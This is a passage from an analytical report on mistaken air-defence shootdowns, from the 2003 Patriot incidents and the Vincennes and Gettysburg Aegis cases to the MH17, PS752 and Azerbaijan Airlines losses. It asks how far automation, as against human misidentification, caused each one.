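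The software also contributed to the error. Its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A crew could not rewrite the criteria in a minute, but it could delay firing. If this crew had done so, the board concluded, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the clearest case of an error that a supervisor could have overcome, although the crew had been trained not to wait.

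Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. In the F-16 incident the next day, a real anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery and damaged its radar but injured nobody. This gives some idea of the danger, but it was only one missile, and the crew may have been sheltering elsewhere when it hit.

Poor communications made the decision harder. The Tornado battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. When the Ministry of Defence calls the battery's operation "autonomous", it means only that. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace. A minute might have been enough to ask one question over the radio. Before the flight, commanders could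 have taken the better option of restricting the battery's right to fire until its equipment arrived.

Better communication links do not help if everyone on the network has the same wrong information. In the F/A-18 case, the two batteries and the command centre could talk to each other, and doing so made them more certain of the mistake. CNAS thinks electromagnetic interference probably caused the track. If so, it may have misled several Patriot radars at once, which would make their agreement poor evidence that the missile existed.

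The operators could also have asked the computer for more details of the track, including whether its speed was that of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the interceptors launched before anyone at White's battery could check. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile and received an order to launch. The officers there, who were further from the front and had more time, waited, examined the flight data and did not fire.

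The day after it shot down White, the battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held fire. If Riggs's sources are right, crews could resist a wrong label once they knew how the system failed.

A speed check could have saved White if the radars had detected the jet and the system had mislabelled it, because the display would have shown an aircraft's speed. But if the track was false, the computer would have calculated its speed from the same bad data and might have shown a missile's speed. A careful operator could then have checked the display and still fired.

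The order to make the launchers ready was a different sort of error. A supervisor could have avoided it by knowing that the computer was in automatic mode, but the commanders who wanted a second look had set up a safeguard that depended on everyone remembering the mode under pressure. An order that means "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another will sooner or later cause an accident. The people who write the procedures are better placed to prevent it than an officer who thinks a missile is on its way.

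The rules also failed to protect an aircraft that the computer had labelled a missile. A Patriot commander quoted in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* explained that a battery could not engage an unknown aircraft in an approved flight corridor, even if its IFF was not working. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, saying that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane. Both points are sensible, but they cover only targets identified as aircraft. A limit on where or when the battery could fire would have protected misidentified aircraft too.

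After White's death the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. This protected misidentified aircraft, but Hawley pointed out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and the rule was never tested because no more Iraqi missiles needed intercepting. The Army later changed its training and command arrangements, but mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in a 2006 test of new Patriot software.

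### The Ukrainian F-16

Ukraine lost its first F-16 in August 2024, and Patriot fire was one of the causes under investigation. Trench Art cites only "unconfirmed reports" that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot it down. These reports do not establish the cause, nor do they show what was on the battery's screen, which mode the system was in or whether anyone ordered a launch. Even if a Patriot hit were confirmed, the computer may have mislabelled the jet, a person may have misread a correct label, or an interceptor may have missed a real Russian missile and hit the F-16 instead. The loss is therefore not evidence that the faults of 2003 have returned.

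## Why did two Aegis cruisers fire on the wrong aircraft?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 another American cruiser, the Gettysburg, destroyed a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both ships had Aegis, and both captains decided to fire. The Patriot crews of 2003 had acted on a wrong symbol on their screens. The Vincennes case is stranger, because the ship's computer tracked the airliner's height, speed and course correctly throughout.

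### Before the airliner took off

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Pentagon's inquiry, and his team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. His *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) covers the morning almost second by second.

American warships had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake. Revised rules of engagement then stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Another order required ships to label every track coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and commanders warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

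On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 10.13 local time. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. At 10.17, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The control tower had not told the pilot about the battle.

### Seven minutes

**10.17.** The ship's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, at 900 feet, and the computer gave it track number 4474. An operator applied the standing label, "unknown assumed enemy". Several people in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights, thought they heard the ship's signals intelligence team report an F-14, but the team denied having said it.

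**10.18.** The frigate Sides, 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over a data link as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer correctly matched both track numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but no flight was due to leave at that time.

**10.20.** The supervisor's IFF console showed a military-mode reply with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14, and an officer labelled the track as one on one of the large screens. The ship's main system had recorded only a civilian-type code, which the airliner had been transmitting since before take-off.

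Fogarty found a likely explanation for the stray reply. The supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the console stayed set to receive replies from the distance of the airfield until somebody adjusted it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply. That day, a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them unusually far.

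**10.21.** The captain's air warfare adviser told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first, but had no time to check the identification. Around this time another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Meanwhile a round had jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

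**10.22.** When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would confirm it was a fighter. His crew received permission to point a fire-control radar at it as a further warning, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that would detect this.

**10.23.** The reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates over an internal voice circuit, reported that it was descending. It was in fact climbing through about 12,000 feet.

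At 10:24:05, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later. The airliner was inside its assigned air corridor, at 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship, when they hit it 21 seconds after launch.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds, and he spent most of that time fighting the boats. He made his decision 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

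### Where the descent came from

The public heard the crew's version first. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The tapes contradicted all of this. The table compares the heights on the tapes with those that two operators on the Vincennes remembered afterwards.

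| Distance from the ship | Height on the tapes | Height an operator recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25 miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment". Once the tactical information coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, though they may have got the idea from him.

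Fogarty also considered two simpler mistakes. The coordinator may have read the distance on his display as height. Or he may have called out only distances, one for each mile, and listeners took "eleven, ten, nine" for thousands of feet. The ship did not record the internal circuit he used, so nobody can replay what he said.

At least one of the altitudes that witnesses remembered probably came from after the missiles hit. An air control supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at a distance of 6 miles. The airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the impact, as it fell. Witnesses may therefore have reconstructed part of the descent later, although somebody did report a descent before Rogers fired.

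The changed track number may also explain why crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when it was doing about 380. At 10.21 the British destroyer Manchester joined the data link, and the airliner's discarded number, 4474, now belonged to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute later an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots.

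Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link, because track number 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once. Someone could still have called up the old number and received correct data about the wrong aircraft. But the match in speed may be a coincidence, and one five-second look would hardly explain repeated reports of a descent.

Whatever its source, the error should have been caught by looking at a console. The captain's adviser had the aircraft's height on a small readout in front of him but did not check it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people and thought them reliable. Rogers did not normally use his own readout either, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

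Rogers had also unintentionally weakened a check on the operators' reports. For the Gulf he had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, and given him radio duties as well. The anti-air warfare coordinator would normally have questioned the reports, but that post went to a less experienced officer who ended up mostly working a console. The tactical information coordinator thought this officer weak and began to take the lead himself.

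### Would a correct report have saved the airliner?

The two commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have been decisive. He argued that even the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would still have been unidentified and the crew would have had to assume it was hostile.

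Crist's view fits Rogers's behaviour better. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because he lacked confirmation. A correct report that the aircraft was still climbing could have given him a reason to keep waiting. But he also believed he had to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, and accurate data would not have changed that limit.

Crowe's argument does identify a weakness in the rules. Under the standing order, an aircraft from Iran was presumed hostile from the start, and an innocent airliner could do little to change that. Rogers counted it against Flight 655 that it was 3 or 4 miles from the centre of its corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner did not answer warnings, but the ship broadcast some of them on a military distress frequency. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not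 listening to the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

The crew gave too little weight to how common airliners were. The timetable for that Sunday listed six airline departures from Bandar Abbas, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. The odds of an airliner were lower than six to one, because older F-4 fighters also used the airfield and a gunfight makes a military flight more likely. American ships in the Gulf also had little practice with airliners. Of the 150 aircraft they had challenged in the month before the shootdown, only two were airliners and 125 were Iranian military.

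### Why the Sides held fire

The Sides, a frigate without Aegis, tracked the same aircraft, pointed a fire-control radar at it and read its civilian code. Two of the frigate's crew watched the aircraft climb and concluded it was a "Haj" flight, the ships' nickname for this regular Iran Air service. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft.

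The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat without recognising it as an airliner. According to Fogarty, he based his judgment on how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals, and precedent. He noted a height of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

The comparison shows that a crew could identify the airliner with simpler equipment. It is weaker evidence that Rogers should have done so in the time he had, because the aircraft was flying past the Sides but towards the Vincennes, which was turning hard with a jammed gun in the middle of a battle. Even so, the captain of the Sides discounted the threat while assuming that the aircraft might be an F-14, so misidentifying it did not have to lead to a launch. Fogarty's inquiry found no record of F-14s being used for bombing, although they could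 be adapted to attack ships.

Nothing in the inquiry's timeline suggests that anyone on the Sides told the Vincennes about the Haj flight. People on the Sides had identified the aircraft more accurately than those on the Vincennes, but by then the Vincennes had been ordered to take tactical control of the Sides.

### Did Aegis work as designed?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and performed excellently. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement.

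The evidence for the first part of this finding is strong, because the tapes were of high quality and the crew of the Sides remembered the same climb and much the same code. The finding is weaker in its use of the words "as designed", since a system can meet its specification and still suit its users badly. The large screens that Rogers and his adviser watched could not show changes in an aircraft's height, so somebody had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to see whether it was climbing. The IFF console stayed set to receive signals from the airfield after the aircraft's symbol had moved away. The computer also changed the aircraft's track number while people were talking about it.

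Crowe recognised some of this. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, he recommended redesigning the displays, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict that the machine was not at fault.

There is also reason to doubt how independent that verdict was. Staff from the Aegis programme office helped analyse the tapes for the inquiry. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that for weeks before Fogarty's findings came out, senior naval officers had feared the shootdown would discredit Aegis, which was already controversial. The investigators also could not recover data from the display system, so they knew what the computer held but not what Rogers and his adviser had called up on their consoles.

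The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would discipline no officer or sailor, including the operators and the captain. Crist had censured one person, but the Defense Department's archive copy of Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, contains an instruction to withdraw the censure.

### The Gettysburg

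Thirty-six years later, the Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). It was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation on 4 December 2025.

The Gettysburg's crew had hardly worked with the carrier. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators' finding that they spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group. The ship rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the air strikes that the carrier launched on the 21st. According to Air Force Times, the air defence plan for that night did not reach every unit, and the air defence commander had not fully approved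 it.

The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it, so he knew that the plan for friendly aircraft had changed. As the jets returned, however, some messages about them went unacknowledged. People on the Gettysburg came to believe that all the jets had landed.

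Two systems should have corrected this belief. Friendly aircraft report their positions over Link 16, a military data network, and answer IFF queries. Link 16 had been failing on the Gettysburg for weeks, and that evening it was down for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, but investigators still listed a fault in the position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

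The IFF faults were intermittent. Old replies stayed on the display, encrypted Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies failed to match the tracks the ships shared. Several of the crew told investigators that such problems were frequent, but TWZ reports that those on watch at the time did not know IFF was not working. A missing reply therefore still looked to them like evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. A senior officer later said that the underlying software problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

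Other sources of information were also poor. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

At about 2.25 a.m. on 22 December, Red Sea time, two F/A-18s were coming in to land on the carrier. The Gettysburg had labelled them "unknown" rather than friendly, and its crew then mistook them for cruise missiles. The ship fired at the first jet. The two airmen aboard the jet watched the missile climb and thought it was meant for a drone, then saw it turn towards them. They ejected just before it destroyed the jet, and both survived. About a minute later the ship fired at the second jet. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

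The strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice friendly markings on what was supposed to be a missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second launch. The rest of the delay mattered because more friendly jets might have been in the air, and the crew had already targeted one of them.

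The Navy's published summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. The full investigation criticised the captain more strongly, finding his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which is probably a slip. The investigation added in the same sentence that action at several levels could have prevented the engagement.

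Hodges had left the ship by then. Some accounts say the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, but officers use this word for any handover. Military.com's report on the handover (2025) says he had finished his tour. The Navy says it took action against those responsible but will not publish what it did.

### How much of the mistake was the machine's?

Neither ship fired automatically. On the Vincennes, one Phalanx gun was in automatic mode but under a "hold fire" order, and the other was out of action. The missiles needed so much human input that the crew had trouble launching them. An operator pressed the button more than 20 times to request guidance for the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons.

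Rogers delayed, asked for warnings and sought a superior's permission rather than simply approving what a machine proposed. The delay could have helped only if better information had arrived, but he received a false report that the aircraft was descending. The superior's permission added little because it depended on the same identification.

On the Vincennes, automation contributed little to the false information. One person misread the IFF reply, and another wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. The system contributed through its displays, which made the aircraft's height hard to see, and through an IFF console that lagged behind the aircraft's symbol. The crew would probably not have shot down the airliner if they had relied more on the computer.

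Automation played a larger part on the Gettysburg, because the equipment failed to show that the jets were friendly. Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, a form of automation bias. An undated blog post, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, claims that the ship's missile system sends an IFF query before every shot and blocks the launch if the target returns the correct Mode 5 reply. If that is true, the last automatic safeguard relied on the same faulty equipment as the crew. But people had also lost count of the returning jets, and the public evidence does not show whether a person or the software changed the classification from "unknown" to "cruise missile".

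The Vincennes crew needed to know that the altitude on the readout was more reliable than the reports on the voice circuit, and the Gettysburg crew needed to know that IFF was not working that night. A general warning to trust the machine less might have helped on the Gettysburg but would have been bad advice on the Vincennes.

The Navy also judged the two captains by different tests. In 1988 Fogarty considered the information that was "available to and used" by Rogers, and found that he had acted prudently. In 2025 investigators judged Hodges's decision against all the information available to him, used or not. Rogers would have found that test harder to meet, because the airliner's true height was on a console within his adviser's reach. He could still have argued that he was fighting gunboats and had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide.

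## Do people make the same mistakes with less automation?

Automation does not appear to be the main cause of mistaken engagements, because they also seem to happen when crews identify the target and decide to fire by themselves. On the Vincennes, the crew misread the situation although the computer had the right data. Since 2014, missile crews have hit three airliners, and other aircraft have apparently brought down four American jets. In most of these cases, a person seems to have made the identification.

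All the weapons used some automation. The Buk, Tor-M1 and Pantsir, the Russian-made systems that hit the airliners, compute tracks and guide their missiles automatically, and a fighter's radar does much the same for its pilot. The cases can still show whether this kind of mistake can happen without a machine that labels the target or starts the attack.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Bode and Watts, whose account relies heavily on press reports, cite the Dutch Safety Board's finding that the weapon was an older model of Buk. They add that investigators traced it to Russia and placed the launch in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies involvement.

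A Buk battery normally has a radar vehicle, a command vehicle and launchers with four missiles each. This launcher was apparently working alone in a field near the town of Snizhne. Its IFF system could identify friendly military aircraft, but the operator had to judge whether anything else was military or civilian. Steve Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons whom Bode and Watts quote, said such a crew would know only that "a target is travelling at 33,000 ft".

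Some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. A crew in separatist territory had reason to expect one, since more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down over the region in the previous four weeks. But the authorities had kept the airspace open to civilian traffic, and all but one of the airlines using it kept to their routes. A steady track at 33,000 feet was therefore quite likely to be an airliner. A crew with no link to air traffic control may not have known that.

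Nobody has publicly established which mode the launcher was in. Bode and Watts think it may have been automatic or semi-automatic, and they quote Zaloga's remark that the Buk does "the rest" once a target symbol is on the screen. But Zaloga was describing what happens after the launch starts, so his remark doesn't show who chose the target. Older Buks may also have had trouble classifying civilian aircraft, because their designers expected a war against NATO. The case probably involved a human misidentification, but the system may have contributed to it.

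### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

The Iranian crew that shot down Flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people, was expecting cruise missiles. Iran had attacked two bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its forces expected the United States to retaliate. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' air forces, said that the air defence network had warned its units several times that missiles were on the way, and that the operator mistook the airliner for one.

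The Tor-M1 is a short-range system on a single vehicle, and crews do not usually connect it to the national radar network. Bode and Watts report that the operator asked for permission to fire but could not get through because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to interpret what he saw, and the crew had failed to realign the launcher with north. The airliner's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor should all have made him doubt that it was a missile.

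In automatic mode the Tor-M1 reportedly targets every object that its IFF does not identify as friendly, which would include an ordinary airliner. But if the operator did call for permission and fail to get through, as reported, then the system was presumably not firing by itself and a person made the decision. This is an inference, and much of the early evidence comes from the force that fired. Iranian officials first called a missile strike "scientifically" impossible, and later had an obvious interest in blaming one operator.

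### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

Much more is publicly known about the missile crew's decision in the third case. On 25 December 2024, during a Ukrainian drone attack, an Embraer 190 from Baku was approaching Grozny in southern Russia when missile fragments hit it. The pilots flew the damaged aircraft across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died.

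In July 2025 the Azerbaijani news site Minval published a leaked statement by the captain in charge of a Pantsir, a short-range gun and missile vehicle. Euronews reported the statement in *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) but could not verify it. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, judged the statement most likely authentic. Its article, *Russian officer’s report on December passenger plane strike published by Azerbaijani media*, describes a telephone call in which the captain confirmed that he had written it.

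The captain wrote that his vehicle detected a possible target at 8.11 a.m. He locked the radar onto it and reported it to his division's command post, which ordered him by phone to destroy it. Fog prevented the optical sight from confirming what it was, and he reported this too. At 8.13 and 30 seconds he told the operator to fire. The fire-control system reported a miss 17 seconds later, and one second after that he ordered a second shot. He gave these readings for the target:

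| Moment | Distance from launcher | Height | Speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Update at 8.13 | 7,000 m | 490 m | 118 m/s |
| First launch | 7,300 m | 697 m | 80 m/s |
| Second launch | 8,000 m | 1,300 m | 120 m/s |

The statement gives 8,000 metres as the object's distance and 1,300 metres as its greatest height. The Insider mistook the distance for the height when it argued that the object could not have been a drone because no drone flies at 432 kilometres an hour and a height of 8 kilometres. The speed is still too high for an ordinary propeller-driven drone, though some jet-powered ones can reach it. The object was also climbing and moving away from the launcher, which should have raised doubts, although an object can do this and still threaten the city the launcher protects. The figures are rough, since they imply a climb of 600 metres in under 20 seconds, which is steeper than an airliner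 normally manages.

The crew had about two and a half minutes before the first shot, far longer than the Iranian operator, but was poorly equipped to use the time. The captain complained of unstable mobile reception and of fibre-optic cables that nobody had connected to his terminal. Caucasian Knot's *Azerbaijani journalists publish names of those involved in AZAL plane crash* summarises an unsourced chronology by Minval, in which the division's radars lost stable track of the airliner between 8.09 and 8.13. If so, the command post could not see the airliner properly when the captain was reporting an unknown object. The division's commander ordered the airspace around Grozny closed at 8.12, although the drone alert had been in force since 3.26. Russian journalists have confirmed only parts of this chronology.

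The preliminary Kazakh report independently supports the timing. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025), the report put two impacts in quick succession at 5.13 Universal Time, or 8.13 in Grozny. If fragments from the first missile had already hit the airliner, the system's report of a miss, which led directly to the second shot, was misleading.

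Official explanations have been much vaguer. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin blamed a Ukrainian drone in the area and "technical malfunctions" in the air defence system, according to the Kremlin transcript *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025). He said that two missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the aircraft, possibly because they self-destructed. Russia and Azerbaijan agreed on compensation in April 2026. The English text published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system". The Russian state news agency TASS translated the same phrase as an "unintentional strike".

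The difference matters because "unintended operation" suggests that a launcher went off by itself, whereas a crew can make an unintentional strike by aiming at the wrong thing. Neither version includes the system's mode or who decided. If the captain's statement is genuine, he and his superiors meant to fire but were wrong about the target. However, he had his own reasons to stress the phone order and the fog.

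A final official finding may not settle this. According to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*, Kazakhstan's investigators concluded in their interim report that parts of a warhead had presumably caused the damage, but they could not establish where the warhead came from. They had not finished their full report by the first anniversary of the crash, and by then Russia had told Azerbaijan that it had closed its criminal case.

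### Fighter pilots over Kuwait and Hormuz

A fighter pilot, unlike a missile crew, can sometimes fly closer and look. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that the jets "were mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses".

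A day later, people familiar with the incident told reporters that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, and that ground fire, which most readers would understand by "air defenses", was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15s. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, still called that claim uncorroborated in June, and no final official finding appears to have come out since.

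A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who meets an unknown aircraft beyond visual range should first send an IFF query. If there is no friendly reply, the pilot should move in to identify the aircraft by eye, and may fire only if it shows hostile intent. He thought it would be hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. He also inferred from the crews' survival that a small heat-seeking missile had hit each jet from behind, which would fit an attack by another fighter. Nobody has said publicly whether the jets' IFF was on.

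Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had bombed a US Army camp in Kuwait from two F-5 jets, and that the resulting confusion had caused the shootdowns. Their story is convenient for Iran and lacks independent support. But Central Command mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft that morning, so a Kuwaiti pilot could reasonably have expected to meet Iranian aircraft.

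The losses quickly prompted an argument about AI. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), a commentary published on 5 March, said the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot and asked why the Patriot's software would confuse a fighter with a ballistic missile. The writer mentioned the report about an F/A-18 and conceded that the cause might never be known. Even a confirmed Patriot launch would have been weak evidence about AI without information on who or what had identified the jets. If the later reports are right, a pilot had a chance to look at the three friendly aircraft and still fired on them.

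Less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the pilot, who survived, ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) treats this assessment as confirmation of friendly fire, but the full investigation has only begun, and Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly.

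The command did not name the type of the other aircraft. *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) cites earlier press reports that the other aircraft was a fighter and that the F-16 was one of a pair. Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and American forces in the area. A crew hunting drones might mistake a jet for one, which would be a failure of human identification. Alternatively, a missile meant for a drone might lock onto the jet instead, without anyone having misidentified it.

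### Who identified the target, and with what?

| Loss | Who identified the target | What was missing | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Probably the crew; mode unknown | Command and radar vehicles, civil flight data | Unknown |
| Ukraine International 752 | Reportedly one operator | Correct alignment, contact with superiors | About 10 seconds |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | A captain and his command post, by his account | Clear view, reliable link, steady track of the airliner | About 2½ minutes |
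| Three F-15Es, Kuwait | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Unknown; IFF status unclear | Unknown |
| F-16, Hormuz | Unknown; reportedly in another US fighter | Unknown | Unknown |

The crews that hit the airliners all seem to have lacked a usable picture of civilian air traffic, and each expected an attack or an enemy aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position. Lack of time explains these mistakes less than one might expect. The Pantsir crew had about fifteen times as long as the Iranian operator, but the extra minutes did not help because the crew had neither a clear view nor better information from the command post.

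People can make this mistake without a machine that chooses the target for them. The evidence for this is good for Flight 8243, if the captain's statement is genuine, and fairly good for Flight 752 and the F-15Es. These cases do not show that automation is harmless, or that it has no effect on how often the mistake happens. Measuring that effect would require a count of the times crews looked at a doubtful track and correctly held fire, which armed forces do not publish.

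A list of disasters can mislead because it leaves out how many tracks each mode handled. Suppose crews in manual mode judge 50,000 doubtful tracks and wrongly shoot down five aircraft, while batteries in automatic mode handle 2,000 and wrongly shoot down two. The list would show more human mistakes than automatic ones, but the automatic batteries would have been wrong once in 1,000 tracks and the crews only once in 10,000. With different totals, automatic mode could be the safer one.

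Even true error rates would need careful interpretation, because a commander is more likely to switch on automatic mode during a heavy missile attack, when the sky contains more real threats and perhaps fewer airliners. A fair comparison would need crews and machines to judge similar tracks under similar conditions, which is possible in a simulator but rarely happens in war.

### The critics' reply

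Bode and Watts would not accept these cases as evidence in favour of automation. They argue that officials prefer to blame "human error" because it spares them from examining the automated features of their weapons. Iran's response to Flight 752 fits this argument well. After Flight 8243, however, Putin blamed a technical malfunction, although the captain's statement describes a series of human decisions. Governments seem to choose the explanation that damages them least, so an official verdict of either kind is poor evidence by itself.

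A stronger reply is that automation adds new errors. Patriot's false missile tracks in 2003 and the stale IFF replies on the Gettysburg came from equipment, and a person identifying aircraft through binoculars could not have produced them. Automation may also remove some human errors, so the total could go up or down.

Machines running the same software can also all make the same mistake, which separate crews usually do not. In another invented example, twenty batteries each encounter a different airliner with an unusual flight path. If each crew has an independent 5% chance of firing, the average is one shootdown, and ten or more are extremely unlikely. Now suppose that all twenty batteries run the same software in automatic mode, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a rule that makes them fire on such airliners. The average is still one shootdown, but there is a 95% chance of none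 and a 5% chance of twenty, unless somebody switches the batteries off in time.

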